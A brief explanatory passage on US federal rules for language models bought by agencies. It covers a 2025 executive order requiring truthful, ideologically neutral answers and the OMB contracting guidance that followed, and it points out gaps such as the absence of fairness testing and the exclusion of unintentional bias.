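The US federal rules are much narrower. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

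In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Agencies must ask suppliers for documents such as a model card (a summary of how a model works and its limits) and for a way to report biased answers. They can also request more detail about training and tests for bias.

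Neither the order nor the guidance, as issued, requires a supplier to test whether different groups of users get equally good answers. The word "intentionally" also excludes accidental bias, so an agency enforcing that part of the order would first have to show that the developer intended the bias. Because the rules work through contracts, they give members of the public no right to inspect the chatbots they use at home.
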